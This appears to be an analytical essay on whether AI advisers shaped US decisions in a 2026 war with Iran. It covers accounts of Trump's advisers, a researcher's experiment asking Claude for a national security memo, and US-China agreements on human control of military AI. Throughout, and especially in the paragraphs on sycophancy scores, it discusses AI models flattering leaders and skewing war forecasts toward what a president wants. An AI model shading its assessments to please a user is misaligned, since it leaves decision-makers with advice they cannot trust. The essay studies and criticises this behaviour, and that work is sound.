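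Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, made a more careful case in what he called a "hot take". *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* begins with a remark he overheard from a diplomat whose country was not a main participant in the war. The diplomat thought that the United States had underestimated Iran's resilience, overrated the chances of regime change and failed to foresee Iran's countermoves. The diplomat added that AI had "presumably" contributed to the strategy and seemed to have been better at operations.

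Marcus gives three reasons why AI might fail at strategy: it lacks a robust model of the world, it performs poorly in situations unlike those in its training data, and it flatters its users. He adds that it is not hard to imagine senior officials at the Department of War succumbing to flattery. Almost every step in his argument is an inference. Nobody in the essay reports seeing a strategic assessment by an AI, and Marcus only imagines that flattery swayed officials. His first two reasons would also apply to an AI that never flattered anyone. If an AI predicted a quick victory because its model of Iran was poor, making it less agreeable would not have corrected the prediction.

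### Permission from elsewhere

Accounts of Trump's decision to go to war do not attribute any role to AI. They describe human advisers who told him that the plan for regime change would not work.

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* uses press reports to reconstruct how Trump decided to go to war with Iran despite doubts and warnings within his administration. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came to Washington in early February and argued that force could quickly shatter Iran's military and might bring down its government. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, reportedly called the regime-change scenario "farcical", and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, dismissed it with an obscenity. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out the operational risks without recommending for or against war. Vice President JD Vance was reportedly sceptical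 about escalation. The intelligence agencies had also warned that the Strait of Hormuz was vulnerable.

*Just Security* calls this "permission capture", a breakdown in which good intelligence is available but has less influence because the president prefers to listen to people who give him permission to act. They may be a foreign leader, a loyalist, or an adviser who has learned that disagreeing has consequences. Unlike in groupthink, advisers told the president their doubts. But the president didn't need everyone to agree with Netanyahu. The system "only needed enough affirmation to turn dissent into caution", and then to make caution look like weakness.

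*Just Security* considers and rejects a more generous reading, that Trump may have faced disputed evidence and made a defensible choice that turned out badly. The bluntness of the reported warnings counts against this reading. But the reports rely heavily on unnamed insiders, and after a war goes wrong, officials have good reason to tell journalists they opposed it.

RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, by two analysts at the British defence think tank, broadly supports the account but with a different emphasis. Weeks before the war, the CIA reportedly thought that hardliners from Iran's Revolutionary Guards might replace Khamenei if he died, but did not treat any outcome as certain. The paper portrays a president who relied on a small circle and followed his gut, with intelligence officials "on the outside looking in". If that is right, the warnings were even less likely to be heeded, because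 many of the people who could have pressed them were not in the room.

Yet Trump's government relied on intelligence throughout the operation. The CIA had reportedly pinpointed Khamenei's location, and RUSI describes this as decisive in the choice to strike immediately. Officials could therefore affect the timing and targets of the strikes while having little effect on whether the war began, and AI may well have had a similar role.

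RUSI also thinks that the nearly bloodless capture of Venezuela's president in January inflated Trump's expectations of Iran. A chatbot may therefore have played an indirect part, since Trump had come away from the operation impressed with Grok's forecast. But the operation's success, rather than the forecast, probably encouraged him, and there is no public evidence that he asked Grok about Iran.

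The episode weakens the hope that a more honest AI would prevent wars. Trump had already set aside honest advice from the head of the CIA and the secretary of state, and a candid model would only have added another warning. The sycophantic model that Omar imagines might not have made much difference either, because Netanyahu and others had already given Trump permission.

A sycophantic AI would matter more to a leader who has no such ally. Without the AI model, the president in the invented case would have had to wait for the defence minister, who doubted that there had been an attack. Netanyahu had to travel to Washington to make his argument, and everyone knew what he wanted, whereas an AI model can approve a leader's plan within seconds and looks neutral.

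*Just Security* proposes that Congress receive a record of what intelligence agencies believed before a president used force, including their confidence, their dissents and the assumptions behind the plan. The record could also include any AI assessment that reached the president, along with the prompt. Investigators could then put the same question to the AI in neutral words, which would be a much better way to settle a claim like Omar's than arguing about it without access to the record.

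### Claude's memo on attacking Iran

Alex de Waal, a researcher on conflict at Tufts University, tried to find out what an AI adviser would have told Trump. As he describes in World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he asked Claude for a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president. It was to rely on public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier, and to set out the possible outcomes and risks of joining an Israeli attack that began with the assassination of Iran's supreme leader. Claude produced it in about four minutes, with these odds:

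| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rapid political collapse in Iran | 10–15% |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% |
| Stalemate, with hardliners consolidating power | 35–45% |
| A deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards, as in Venezuela | Speculative, near zero |

The memo would have been useful on 26 February. It predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear, warned that Israel and the United States would want different things from the war, and recommended weighing alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage.

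However, it does not show that Claude would have resisted a president who wanted war, because the prompt gave no sign that the president had a preference. If anything, the prompt leaned towards caution, since it included a request for the risks of Iranian retaliation but not for the benefits of attacking. A test of sycophancy would need at least one more memo, written for a president who had typed something like "I am convinced that the regime will collapse within days."

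The scoring method that Botas and colleagues used for factual claims allows a rough estimate of how far a model might shift its forecast towards a president's view. Suppose a model tells an undecided president that the chance of rapid collapse is 12.5 per cent. If the president seemed 90 per cent sure of a collapse, a model with a score of 19, which Claude Fable 5 received when users gave instructions, would raise its estimate to about 18 per cent. A model with a score of 70, which GLM-5.2 received, would raise it to about 40 per cent. The higher estimate would be dangerously optimistic, though still below an even chance. These scores come from claims about existing facts, so they may not carry over to forecasts of war.

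Hindsight may also have improved the memo. De Waal confirmed that all its sources dated from 26 February or earlier. But a model that had learned about the war in training could pick out the early articles that turned out to be right, and so could a search engine that ranks pages by how often people have cited them since. His prompt also specified that the attack would begin with the killing of the supreme leader, which is how the war began.

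An anecdote from a reader of Marcus's essay avoids this problem, if it is accurate. The reader reported asking DeepSeek, just before the war, how likely the Trump administration was to replace Iran's government with one it found tolerable, and said the answer was basically zero. There is no transcript to check. A sounder version of de Waal's exercise would use a model whose training ended before the war and an archive frozen on 26 February, and would run each prompt many times.

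Even a clear forecast would be hard to judge from one war. Iran's government didn't collapse quickly, which is consistent with a forecast of a 10 to 15 per cent chance of a quick collapse, but also with a forecast of 40 per cent.

### Keeping a human involved

In November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reached an understanding on military AI. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). This is broader than the position Joe Biden and Xi took two years earlier, which covered decisions on the use of nuclear weapons (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*,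 2024). Neither government has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The rule addresses a machine that attacks without permission, but a sycophantic adviser influences the human whom the rule keeps in charge. If the president reads the agreeable staff paper and orders a strike on the naval base, a human has made the decision, so nobody has broken the rule. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note a similar gap in the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, which does not cover systems that analyse intelligence or recommend courses of action. They want it to require a named person to answer for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. That would help with accountability, but the named person could still be relying on a model that agreed with them.

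Two other agreements might help more. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, and that their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A call to the other capital can provide information that neither the leader nor the model has. The other side may be lying when it denies firing a torpedo, but it can also offer to let divers from both navies examine the wreck.
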